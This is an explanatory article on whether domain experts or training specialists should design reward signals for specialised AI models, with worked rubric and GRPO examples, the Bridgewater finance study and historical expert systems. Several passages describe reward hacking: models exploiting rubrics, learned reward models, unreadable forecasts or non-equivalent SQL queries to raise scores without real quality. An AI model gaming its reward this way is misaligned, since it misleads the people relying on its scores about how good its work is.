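# Domain Experts and Training Specialists in the Design of Reward Signals for Specialised AI Models

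## What a reward signal is and who builds it

In reinforcement learning, a computer system attempts a task, receives a score for each attempt, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use this method late in training, after a model has learned from a very large body of writing to continue text. The score, called the reward signal, measures how good an attempt was. It is easy to produce for arithmetic. For a discharge letter, a supply contract or a company valuation, somebody first has to decide what good work looks like, and then find a way for a machine to recognise it thousands of times.

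Designing a reward signal takes two kinds of knowledge that one person rarely has. A domain expert, such as a physician, lawyer or investor, works in the field the model will serve. A training specialist knows reinforcement learning and reward design but has not practised in that field. AI companies pay both, and people in the industry disagree about how much each contributes.

### How a score changes a model

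Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the trade for the research organisation Epoch AI, describe the training cycle as follows. The model receives a task, which consists of an instruction and often a working environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. It makes several attempts, and a grader, which can be a program, a language model or a person, scores each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, so that the strategies behind the better attempts become more likely. The model does not have to be shown a correct answer at any point in this process.

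Several of the studies discussed below use the same algorithm for the last step, group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the method samples a group of answers from the current model (64 in the original experiments), scores them all, and converts each score r into an "advantage" by comparing it with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean) / std

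Four attempts that score 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0 have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.28, so their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The update makes the fourth attempt more probable and the first less probable, and has almost no effect on the other two. A separate penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its earlier version.

Under this formula, the absolute level of the scores does not matter. A harsh grader and a lenient one have the same effect on training if they put the attempts in the same order with the same relative spacing, so the grader needs to rank attempts as a good practitioner would. A group in which every attempt gets the same score carries no information. This is why the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and why one of them would discard a task once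 the model passes it about 70% of the time.

Third, the basic version of GRPO gives every word of an answer the same advantage. A physician may have six separate remarks about a reply, but the model receives one number for the whole of it. Lastly, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to lopsided groups, a bias that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. One success among eight attempts receives an advantage of 2.65, whereas each success in a group that is half right receives 1. If the grader marked that lone success by mistake, the error is reinforced as strongly as possible.

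### Four sources of reward

The simplest grader is a program that checks the attempt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes such rewards for mathematics, code and logic. The model must put its final answer in a fixed place, where a rule compares it with the known solution, and a second reward covers the format. In chip design, engineers describe circuits in a language called Verilog. *VeriReason* (2025) describes training a model to write Verilog, using automatically generated test programs that each feed at least 100 different input patterns to the circuit. In finance, Barber and Denain mention a replica of the Bloomberg terminal, the data service that traders use. The model must find the five-year growth rates of a list of companies, and the grader compares its figures with the correct ones. Such checks are consistent and cheap to run,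 but they can miss differences in quality. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the same software tests although some reflect much better engineering decisions.

When no program can check an answer, developers often use a rubric instead. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one task or a family of tasks. A model judge, which is a language model acting as grader, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used this method in medicine and science. Its rubrics have 7 to 20 items each, labelled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers (answers that count as correct or exemplary) because human-written rubrics in these fields were scarce and expensive.

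A third source is a reward model that learns from preferences. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and a separate model learns to predict their choices. Its prediction then serves as the reward. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) trained a clinical dialogue agent this way, using comparisons from both human raters and language models. This method lets a clinician prefer one consultation to another without having to say why, but nobody can directly inspect what the reward model has learned. DeepSeek's team avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks after observing that they are prone to reward hacking, in which the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not.

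The fourth source is an outcome in the world. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a model states the probability p that an event will occur. Once the event has resolved (y = 1 if it happened, 0 if not), the reward is −(p − y)², the negative of what forecasters call the Brier score. A forecast of 0.8 earns −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it does not. The average reward is highest when the forecast matches the true probability. If that probability is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 earns −0.21 on average and a forecast of 0.9 earns −0.25. *FutureWorld* (2026) applies the same reward, with GRPO, to questions whose answers nobody yet knows. In protein engineering, the outcome can come from laboratory experiments. Stocco, Artigues-Lleixà and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Guides Generative Protein Language Models*, fed experimental results back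 to a model that designs proteins, and in the final round 16 of 22 designs bound their target, a receptor called EGFR. The whole campaign tested fewer than 100 variants, not many more than the number of answers GRPO in its original form samples for a single question. Outcomes are hard to dispute, but they tend to be slow, few and expensive.

### HealthBench and the arithmetic of a rubric

The standard example of expert-written rubrics is HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. It is a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing models, but it uses the same format as rubric-based training. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes it, HealthBench has 5,000 conversations between a model and either a patient or a health professional, and 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote 48,562 distinct criteria for them. *ClinConsensus*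 (2026), a similar Chinese benchmark, adds that the median conversation has 11 criteria, that a single model, GPT-4.1, does the grading, and that most of the conversations are model-generated. The physicians' expertise therefore lies mainly in the criteria. Each criterion concerns accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. One subset has 3,671 conversations and 34 criteria on which several physicians agreed, and another has 1,000 conversations that were especially hard for leading models.

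Criteria in HealthBench carry between −10 and +10 points, and negative points attach to undesirable behaviour. To turn such a list into a training reward, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give this formula:

R = [ Σ w·g over positive criteria + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over negative criteria ] / Σ |w| over all criteria

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and g is 1 if the model judge finds that the criterion holds for the answer and 0 otherwise. An answer therefore earns credit for each desired property it has and each undesired property it lacks, and R lies between 0 and 1.

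Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) test their own company's clinical assistant, DR. INFO, in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*. One case, in which the assistant did badly, shows how a rubric score is calculated. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia has a large joint bleed that clotting factor has not stopped, and that the patient's blood pressure is still dropping. The assistant recommends fluids and more clotting factor. The rubric has four criteria.

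| Criterion | Weight | Does it hold? | Credit in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | 0 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Yes | 7 |
| Recommends clotting factor and gives a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The absolute weights add up to 35, so R = 7/35 = 0.20. If the answer had opened with an instruction to call the intensive care team, it would have scored the first 10 points and avoided the penalty, and R would have been 27/35, or 0.77.

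HealthBench's rule is slightly different. It adds up the points of all criteria that hold, including the negative ones, and divides by the positive points only, which here gives (7 − 10)/25 = −0.12. Published accounts differ on how to treat a negative result. Ravichandran and colleagues raise it to 0, whereas *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) lets the score of a single conversation stay below zero. The choice would matter in training. Without the cut at zero, the two formulas differ, for any given task, only by an added constant and a change of scale, and GRPO's normalisation removes both. With the cut, every answer with a negative total gets the same score. The reply above, which at least mentioned fluids, would then get the same score as one with nothing right in it, and the model could not learn that the first is less bad.

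Both formulas also let enough small merits offset a serious omission. ClinConsensus instead gives zero credit to any answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria, a threshold its physicians helped set. This seems sensible for a final examination, but it would have a drawback as a reward, because a model that never reaches the threshold would get the same score, zero, for every attempt.

### What each kind of expert knows, and tends to miss

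The four criteria of the haemophilia rubric show clinical knowledge but a lack of training expertise. Only someone who has looked after bleeding patients would insist that the call for help come in the first two sentences and outweigh the fluids. A training specialist with a medical textbook might well have reversed the weights. But the rubric also has problems that a physician has little reason to notice. The first two criteria penalise the same omission, which therefore controls 20 of the 35 points. The fourth requires both a recommendation of clotting factor and a dose. Mahmoud and colleagues found that model judges often credit such a criterion when the answer meets only half of it, and doing so here would raise the score from 0.20 to 0.43.

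Domain experts know what good work is, which errors are dangerous and which are merely untidy, and what a competent colleague would leave out. They tend to miss that a machine will apply their criteria literally and sometimes wrongly, and that the model will make many attempts and drift towards whatever earns points. For example, a software engineer who sets a repair task knows the correct repair but may not think to hide later versions of the code, which contain it. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned this loophole.

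The training specialist thinks about such problems from the start. The forecasting work above required a choice of reward for cases where the model fails to produce a readable probability. One option was −1, the worst possible reward. The other was −0.25, the reward that a forecast of 0.5 always earns. This milder penalty keeps training from collapsing, but a model whose forecasts are worse than a coin toss could then gain by making them unreadable. Knowledge of politics or economics would not help with that choice. However, the specialist lacks the subject knowledge to judge the content of an answer. In *Auriel's RL Data Pet Peeves Mini-Series*, the blogger Auriel imagines an engineer who writes a rubric for contracts after an afternoon of online searching. The rubric checks that the expected sections exist and that the word count is in range, whereas a senior partner would check whether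 the liability clause actually limits liability.

In practice, the division between the two roles is less clear. When Barber and Denain asked what it takes to write good tasks, one founder of a company that builds training environments ranked domain knowledge and expert prompting above machine-learning skills. Others named product sense, which is a feel for how people really use a tool, and long experience with the newest models. One researcher thought a heavy user of coding assistants may judge the limits of current systems better than an AI researcher does. A physician can acquire this familiarity with models without learning any reinforcement learning.

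### Who does the work, and at what price

According to Barber and Denain, three groups build the tasks and graders: start-ups that specialise in training environments; firms such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell human-labelled data and now sell environments too; and teams inside the AI companies, which have lately taken more of the work in-house. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. A single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, and rarely as much as $20,000. They cite an estimate by the company Mechanize that training on one task uses about $2,400 of computing, so a task that teaches the model nothing wastes that money as well as its purchase price.

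These prices fit the reported hours. The physicians behind ClinConsensus needed 8 to 16 hours to write a case with its criteria, and independent review took another 2 to 4. At $105 an hour, Mercor's average rate according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, a case would cost $1,050 to $2,100, around the top of the usual range. ClinConsensus gives a far lower estimate of about RMB 1.6 million for 2,500 cases, or RMB 640 each. It calls this an order-of-magnitude figure, and the estimate deserves little weight because it implies less than RMB 70 an hour for physicians.

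Mercor, which finds professionals and places them on AI projects, has become the best-known firm in the market. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a CNN report by Gold from February 2026, follows one of its contractors, an emergency physician who used to teach at Stanford. She questions a model as a patient would and as a doctor would, and intervenes when the reply is misleading, alarmist or unsafe. Mercor's experts write a rubric in consultation with others in their field and then grade by it. This works less well in some fields than in others. When the company hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon* to write rubrics for humour, it had difficulty because people disagree about what is funny.

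Gold cites an estimate that the industry is worth at least $17 billion, and reports that Mercor was paying its experts more than $1 million a day. By the summer, Mercor put the figure at $4 million a day on its website. It is less clear how many people that covers. Mercor claims on its website to have a network of more than five million domain experts. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, has spoken of over 100,000, and CNN has reported that tens of thousands work with the company.

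Pay varies just as widely. The Swedish business outlet Dagens PS, in *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* (2026), reported that Mercor advertised $110 to $250 an hour to doctors, $60 to $150 to lawyers and $60 to $180 to finance specialists, while Mercor's compilation of salary data put the average AI trainer's pay at $31. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, gives a median of $50 across 3,262 advertised rates. The board's *AI Training Rate Card* shows that on 4 December 2026, for law, medicine and finance together, the best-paying platform advertised $300 an hour and the worst-paying $24. Advertised rates are not earnings, and the board makes money from referrals, but a gap that wide suggests that "expert-written" covers very different levels of expertise.

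People in the trade disagree about what is scarce. According to Dagens PS, Foody says that AI companies want three to four times as many experts as Mercor can supply, and Mercor claims on its website that "the bottleneck isn't compute, it's human expertise". One of the founders who spoke to Barber and Denain said that finding experts is not that hard, and that the difficulty lies in managing them and checking their work. Each of them identifies as scarce roughly what their own firm sells. But the second view also has support from a buyer. A researcher at one of the newer AI companies described the same struggle to motivate contractors and to make sure that they are not simply passing the work to a language model.

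Mercor, which requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, admitted to Mint in *Job seekers find a new source of income* (2026) that some of them have used AI to criticise AI output. An anonymous communications specialist on another project told Bianet in *Humans in the machine* (2026) that the client sharply cut the time for each task, withheld pay for work that ran over, and tripled the workforce. This is a single account, but a physician under time pressure may well write a worse rubric than the same physician with ample time.

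Most firms that describe this work in public also sell it, which matters when weighing their claims. Labelbox's *Knowledge work rubrics for frontier RL* is a sales page for a service in which experts "define what matters" and the company turns their judgement into scorecards. Scale AI, which sells expert data, reports in its post on *rubrics as rewards* that rubrics written with expert guidance outperform those written without it. Mahmoud and colleagues also work at Scale AI, but their paper on how models exploit rubrics deserves somewhat more trust because it documents a weakness in something their employer sells.

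## The case for putting domain experts in charge of the signal

On one view, practitioners in a field should decide what the signal should reward, and training specialists should build the system that implements their decisions. This is because training pushes a model towards whatever earns reward. If the signal rewards features that no practitioner cares about, further training produces work that impresses outsiders but that practitioners consider worse.

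### What a senior partner would check

In *Your Rubric Was Written by Someone Who Has Never Done the Job*, Auriel calls the rubric written after an afternoon of online searching one of the most common failures she sees in AI laboratories. In her contract example, the engineer's list covers only the document's sections, format and word count. The senior partner, who has 15 years in contracts, checks the liability clause, whether the governing law suits the jurisdiction, and whether the payment terms contain an ambiguity the other side would exploit. The partner also checks whether the force majeure clause, which excuses a party when outside events prevent performance, covers realistic events, and whether a non-compete clause would be enforceable in the state concerned.

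A contract that ruins the client could pass every check on the engineer's list. The list would also be nearly useless for training, because GRPO learns from differences in score between attempts at the same task. Current models almost always produce a contract with the usual sections, so most attempts would earn full marks, and any differences would most likely come from the word count.

Auriel makes this argument from the training side. In *You never spend time with your model and we can ALL tell*, she draws on years of work on models including Google's Gemini to criticise a habit of her own profession. Her evidence is experience rather than measurements. She prefers to collect both rubrics written from a practitioner's point of view and Elo scores, which are ratings computed from many pairwise comparisons, and she expects the whole training team, not only the experts, to keep revising the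 rubric. She insists, however, that only people who have worked in the field can get the starting point right. She adds that seniority matters, because a first-year associate and a senior partner would score the same contract very differently.

One weakness of the example is that any engineer can now copy the partner's checks, which take up only a few lines on a public web page. But copying them would not transfer much of the partner's knowledge. The checks include whether the indemnification clause limits liability "appropriately" and whether the force majeure clause covers "realistic" scenarios. They list what to examine but leave out most of the knowledge a partner would use to assess it, so in rubric-based training a model judge has to decide what is appropriate or realistic.

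### Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who became a philosopher, explained in the 1960s why such lists fall short. He held that people know things they cannot tell. Most people can pick out a familiar face among a million others, yet cannot say how they do it. Polanyi traced this to two kinds of awareness, focal and subsidiary. A lawyer reading a contract has focal awareness of what the contract will do and subsidiary awareness of individual phrases, noticing them only through their bearing on that. People can describe what they attend to focally, but are uncertain or entirely ignorant of what they merely rely on. He added that attending wholly to a single particular destroys its meaning. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, he drew on Gestalt psychology, the study of how people perceive wholes, to argue that parts look different inside a whole than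 they do in isolation.

To write a rubric, an expert has to take a judgement apart and consider each piece by itself, which Polanyi warned against. On his account, a list of correct criteria can still miss what made the judgement good. For example, a contract's cap on liability may look sound on its own but be worthless because an indemnity three pages later falls outside it. A rubric can include a criterion for this problem, but only if the expert thinks of it in advance.

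The law scholars Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins describe how lawyers acquire such knowledge in the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *The training crisis* (2026). Lawyers draft hundreds of clauses, sit in dozens of negotiations, and have a senior partner harshly criticise their work and explain why. Roberts and Wilkins call the result *metis*, a Greek word for practical wisdom, and estimate that it takes years or decades to acquire, while people can learn to use AI well in weeks or months. They conclude that domain expertise is the binding constraint on good results from AI. This only partly supports the case for experts, because the quick skill they have in mind is prompting a finished model, and reward design takes considerably longer to learn.

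Computer scientists ran into the same problem when they built expert systems, programs that reason from rules taken from a specialist. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) looked back on more than a decade of this work at Stanford. His main lesson was that a program's problem-solving power comes primarily from the specialist's knowledge and only secondarily from the method of reasoning. One of his programs, DENDRAL, worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. In one difficult case, its knowledge of a single instrument left over 1.25 million plausible structures. When the team added a simple theory of a second instrument's data, only the correct structure remained.

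Obtaining the knowledge was the bottleneck. Feigenbaum wrote that the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", and took the long apprenticeships of doctors and scientists as a sign of this. Unlike Polanyi, he thought that another person, whom he called the knowledge engineer, could uncover this private knowledge by watching the expert deal with many specific problems.

To build PUFF, a program that diagnoses lung disease from breathing tests, engineers sat with one lung physiologist at a San Francisco hospital, went through 100 chosen cases, and turned what they learned into 55 rules that no textbook contained. One rule assigns emphysema a certainty of 0.9 if the patient's measurements meet four conditions, much like a weighted rubric criterion. After adding rules, the engineers ran more cases and showed the results to the physiologist, who was sometimes surprised or frustrated by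 wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the rules so far. The work took less than 50 hours of the expert's time and less than 20 person-weeks of engineering. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with expert interpretations about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match had to be.

PUFF is therefore evidence that experts are indispensable, and also that engineers can learn a lot from them quickly. Its narrow task and mostly numerical inputs made this easier.

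### The Bridgewater study

In June 2026 the hedge fund Bridgewater and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported a test of the same idea with language models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* begins with a problem that investors face every day: they receive far more documents than they can read and must decide which parts matter. Bridgewater's researchers took six tasks from this routine. Three are yes-or-no classifications:

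- whether a news article is relevant to a senior investment professional;
- whether a central bank document signals the direction of future interest rates;
- whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question.

The other three concern boilerplate, the standard text that recurs from issue to issue. The model has to find where boilerplate begins in a document, find where it begins in an email, and decide whether a research report contains anything else and, if so, on which page the new material ends.

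Accuracy is the share of documents on which a model's answer matches that of Bridgewater's investors. The investors found the tasks trivial but struggled to explain their decisions. For example, they judged an article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland to be irrelevant, but one about a fall in US shares after he threatened China with tariffs to be relevant, although both combine geopolitics and finance.

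Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50% accuracy when the prompt only stated each task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote fuller instructions and reframed some of the tasks. They noticed, for instance, that a small company's stock market listing is financial news but of little interest to an investor who follows whole economies, so they replaced the two labels for news articles with three: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. These changes raised accuracy to the mid-70s, and automatic methods for improving prompts added nothing further. The best model reached 78.2%, below the 80% that Bridgewater's investors had set as the minimum for a tool they could trust.

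For training, the researchers first bought labels from vendors whose workers were not experts, and models trained on these labels did poorly. When the researchers read the models' reasoning, they found that many of the labels were wrong. Experts were too expensive to relabel everything, so the team trained a model on the vendors' labels and then ran it on the same documents. Where the model's answer differed from the label, either the document was hard or the label was wrong. The team sent only those documents to Bridgewater's experts, who decided the correct label. The final test used a separate set of documents.

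This procedure saves a great deal of expert time, but it can miss consistent errors. If the vendors' workers always marked small stock market listings as relevant, a model would learn to do the same, and no expert would see the documents because the model and the labels would agree. The researchers do not report how many labels they used, how many experts took part, how often experts disagreed, or how they handled disagreements.

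For the model, the team chose Qwen3-235B, whose weights are public, and trained it with GRPO. The result fell short of 80%, so they changed the training in several ways. They gave each batch of examples to a single task and rotated through the tasks, instead of mixing them. They adopted a loss function called CISPO, with limits on how strongly any one attempt can move the model. They also added on-policy distillation, which holds the model (the student) close to a teacher model through a penalty in the reward:

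r = reward − β · avg(student_lp − teacher_lp)

advantage = r − avg(r)

Here lp is the log-probability a model assigns to the words of the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The more probable an answer is under the student than under the teacher, the more reward it loses. Every 20 steps, the current student becomes the new teacher, but only if its validation accuracy has reached a new high.

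| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frontier models, plain prompts | about 50% |
| Best frontier model, expert-written prompts | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B before training | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-235B with ordinary GRPO | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-235B with the full recipe | 84.7% |
| Full recipe, without rotating the tasks | 72.2% |
| Full recipe, without the CISPO loss | 74.6% |
| Full recipe, without distillation | 72.4% |
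| Full recipe, with the teacher never updated | 81.6% |

The trained model made 29.8% fewer mistakes than the best frontier model, and each task cost about one fourteenth as much to run.

### How much the labels explain

Thinking Machines Lab presents these results as proof of a point very like Polanyi's, that a prompt can convey only what an expert manages to put into words, whereas training on examples can convey the rest. The figures support this less firmly than they seem to. Instructions written by experts took frontier models from about 50% to the mid-70s, so the investors could put much of what they knew into words, including the subtle distinction between relevant and interesting. The trained model beat the best prompted one by 6.5 points. Knowledge that can't be put into words explains at most that much of the difference, and less if better instructions or a stronger model would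 have closed part of the gap.

Even those 6.5 points are not due to the labels alone. With ordinary GRPO, the trained model scored below the best prompted frontier model. It took the lead only after the researchers changed the batching, the loss function and the distillation, none of which requires knowledge of investing. Without any one of these changes, accuracy falls back to roughly the level of ordinary GRPO, so they seem to work only in combination. The researchers publish no margins of error, so some of this may be chance. They also don't report how the full recipe performs on the vendors' uncorrected labels, which would isolate the experts' contribution. They say that models trained on those labels performed poorly, but give no number.

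The type of task matters too. In three of the six tasks, the model has to find where boilerplate begins or ends, which may depend more on house convention, such as whether a disclaimer's heading belongs to the disclaimer, than on investment judgement. Ordinary GRPO brought the F1 score on the three classification tasks to 89%. F1 combines the share of flagged documents that are relevant with the share of relevant documents that the model finds. Average accuracy over all six tasks was only 73.5%. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests that most of the remaining errors were in the boilerplate tasks.

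According to PYMNTS's *An AI Trained on Wall Street's Own Data Just Beat GPT*, the frontier models failed because the correct answers depended on Bridgewater's private workflows. If so, an excellent investor from another firm might also miss the 80% mark. It would help to know how often Bridgewater's own investors agree with each other, but that figure is missing. If two of them agree on 85% of documents, the trained model has no room left to improve, whereas if they agree on 98%, it still has a lot.

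Both companies gain from the result. Bridgewater owns the data and employs the investors who define the right answers. It chose the six tasks from a larger set because it could make these public, and it says the others show the same pattern. Thinking Machines Lab runs Tinker, the training service the researchers used, and its *One Year of Tinker* (2026) advertises the service as a way to turn a customer's expertise into a custom model. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* notes that the numbers come from the companies' own internal evaluation, and PYMNTS adds that nobody has verified them independently. Bridgewater's version of *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* goes beyond the experiment by crediting "proprietary investor-taste labels, not merely public financial text", since the researchers report no model trained on public financial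 text alone.

The study also compares GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 to support its remark that newer models hardly improve on these tasks. By August, Bridgewater's follow-up work was using GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 as baselines.

### Supplying judgements and writing criteria

Auriel and Bridgewater both argue for domain experts, but in different roles. Auriel wants experts to write the criteria by which a grader scores an answer, whereas the experts in Bridgewater's training gave verdicts on documents without having to state their reasons. People who argue for experts often conflate the two roles, although evidence for one may count against the other. If Polanyi is right that experts know more than they can tell, their written criteria will miss some of what they know, which is a good reason to collect their verdicts and to be wary of their criteria.

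Feigenbaum's group had already built a program, META-DENDRAL, that separated writing the criteria from assessing them. It worked out rules for how molecules break apart in a measuring instrument, using data on molecules of known structure. According to Feigenbaum, these rules rivalled in quality those of the chemists who worked with the group. For one family of complex molecules whose theory chemists had not fully worked out, the program produced new rules that experts judged excellent.

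*Putting Task Expertise into RL to Achieves State-of-the-Art on Text-to-SQL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), from Bridgewater and the University of Illinois, is a more recent case. The model translates business questions into SQL, a language for querying databases, and earns a reward when its query returns the same result as a reference query. The researchers checked 2,500 examples from a widely used training set and found errors in more than half of the reference queries. These errors do serious damage because they reward wrong answers and punish correct ones. OpenAI's o3, a language model, reviewed the examples alongside human experts. When it reported an error, it was right 90.6% of the time, but it caught only 24.5% of the errors the humans found. A different expert checked every proposed correction, and disputed examples went through further rounds until the reviewers resolved the conflict.

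Unlike the June study, this study compares the original examples with the corrected ones by training the same model, Qwen3-235B, on each. The corrected examples raised its accuracy by 16%, 12% and 14% on three benchmarks. A newer model trained only on the corrected examples scored 88.55% on the main benchmark.

Changes to the reward itself brought that figure to 91.37%. The researchers had found that 32.8% of the positive rewards in a trial run went to queries that matched the reference result on the test database but could give a different result on another one. They used a program to test whether the two queries were equivalent, and lowered the reward when they were not. They also penalised answers that failed to turn the background information in the question into explicit conditions. Experts' verdicts thus accounted for most of the gain, and the new criteria came from the people who designed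 the training. These roles overlap, because computer scientists who train models to write SQL usually know SQL well. In medicine or law, the same person would seldom have both skills.

Verdicts without criteria work well when the answer is short, such as whether a document is relevant, because a program can compare the model's answer with the expert's. A contract or a treatment plan has no such label. An expert can give it an overall mark or prefer it to another version, but neither shows which parts of the text were good. Criteria can be more informative here, and the case for expert-written rubrics is strongest for this kind of work. Whether rubrics from experts train better models than rubrics from language models is an empirical question, and several studies have compared the two directly.

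Experts who write criteria may need to understand how a program will use them, as the builders of MYCIN found in the 1970s. MYCIN was a Stanford program that diagnosed blood infections from rules supplied by physicians. Its developers recall in *Knowledge Engineering* that they had expected physicians to write rules without learning how the program combined them, but a physician sometimes had to understand how the program would use a new rule and how it would affect the final diagnosis. Some physicians also struggled to say how certain a new rule was until they could rank it among similar rules. The haemophilia rubric has the same kind of flaw, since it counts one omission twice. A physician who has the last word on a rubric therefore needs to learn how the scores add up and what the model will do with them, or to work with someone who already knows.

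## The case that training specialists can manage without them

The physicians who wrote rules for MYCIN struggled until they understood how the program combined them. A company could conclude that, if the hard part is knowing what a machine will do with a rule, the people who know the machine could write the rules. On this view, training specialists can build a good reward signal from general methods, programs that check answers, and language models that have already learned from medical and legal textbooks. Domain experts would add cost and delay without having the skill the job most requires.

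### The bitter lesson

The historical argument comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Sutton (2019), who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. It concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit ever cheaper computing beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. In 1997 a computer used massive search to defeat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Go followed 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems that contained knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks displaced methods that looked for edges and other features chosen by researchers. Sutton wrote that built-in knowledge always helps in the short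 term and pleases the researchers, but that progress then levels off and the breakthrough comes from more computation.

This argument is nearly the opposite of Feigenbaum's 1977 conclusion that a program's power comes from the domain expert's knowledge. If the argument also holds for rewards, the senior partner's checks on a contract are one more attempt to build in what people know, and they would help this year's models but hold back later ones.

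However, Sutton's examples all concern how a system finds solutions, not what counts as one. The rules of chess and Go settle who has won, so a program can play itself as often as the computers allow and score every game correctly. *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, points out that a program trained on a board game with a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing becomes very good at winning, while swapping the two numbers produces a program that is very good at losing. More computation strengthens either result. Speech recognition has no rulebook, but any literate speaker can tell whether a transcript is right, so the expertise it needed was common and cheap. Law and medicine have no rulebook that settles whether an answer is right, and few people are able to judge.

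Sutton's own textbook makes the same distinction. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, quotes its advice that a reward should specify what the system should achieve, not how. The bitter lesson therefore applies to some expert-written criteria. A rubric that awards a point for each step an experienced physician would take, in the usual order, prevents the model from finding a better order, but a rubric that checks whether the diagnosis was right and whether the patient learned when to return does not. In written work the result and the method are harder to separate, because clients are paying partly for the lawyer's wording.

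### When a program can check the answer

A more recent argument concerns checking. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do: a sudoku may take half an hour to solve and a minute to verify. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier it is to check the results of a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions for such a task:

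- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the result of the check follows the quality of the solution closely;
- the check can rank solutions, not only accept or reject them.

Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that improves solutions by guessing and checking, suits problems where comparing solutions doesn't take a domain expert. One example is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons, since anyone can tell which of two hexagons is smaller.

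Wei adds that preparation can sometimes create an easy check for a task that lacks one. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a thorough set of test cases spares a reviewer from reading the code. This is the strongest argument for the specialists' case, because someone who understands the subject can build that understanding into a checker once, and the training specialist can then run it a million times without consulting anyone.

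The preparation still needs somebody who understands the subject. In mathematics and programming, training specialists can often do it themselves, but even there they make mistakes. For example, Zhu and colleagues found faulty reference queries in SQL training data, and the errors in those queries had been passed on to the checker.

Wei's evidence for the law is also weaker than it looks. He observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them, but he also says that a benchmark that fails the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. If researchers rarely build benchmarks for tasks that are hard to verify, a list of solved benchmarks will consist mostly of verifiable tasks, no matter how well AI does on other tasks.

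One of his own examples of a task that is hard to check is a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a second but which would take years to test for benefits to the general population. A treatment plan is closer to that diet than to a sudoku, which is quick to check. A model judge with a rubric can mark a treatment plan in seconds, and thousands of these checks can run at once. Whether the marks reflect the quality of the plans then depends on the judge and the rubric, and therefore on whoever wrote the rubric.

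### Language models that write the reward

Perhaps the language model itself could write it. Models have read far more medicine and law than any training specialist, and they can write code. The best-known test of the idea took place in robotics, where a reward function is a short program that converts a robot's situation at each moment into a number. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, write reward functions for simulated robots, in a cycle:

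1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. A separate training run optimises a robot for each candidate that works as a program.
3. A fitness function, which measures success at the task, scores each trained robot.
4. GPT-4 receives the best candidate, together with a record of how each part of its reward changed during training, and writes 16 revisions.

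The researchers ran five searches per task, each with five such rounds, so one task could use up to 400 candidates. For a robot hand that turns an object, one of GPT-4's rewards was 0.5 × (closeness to the target rotation) + 0.3 × (closeness of the fingers) − 0.2 × (a penalty for spinning too fast). When the researchers left out the record of the reward's parts and gave GPT-4 only the fitness scores, its performance on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

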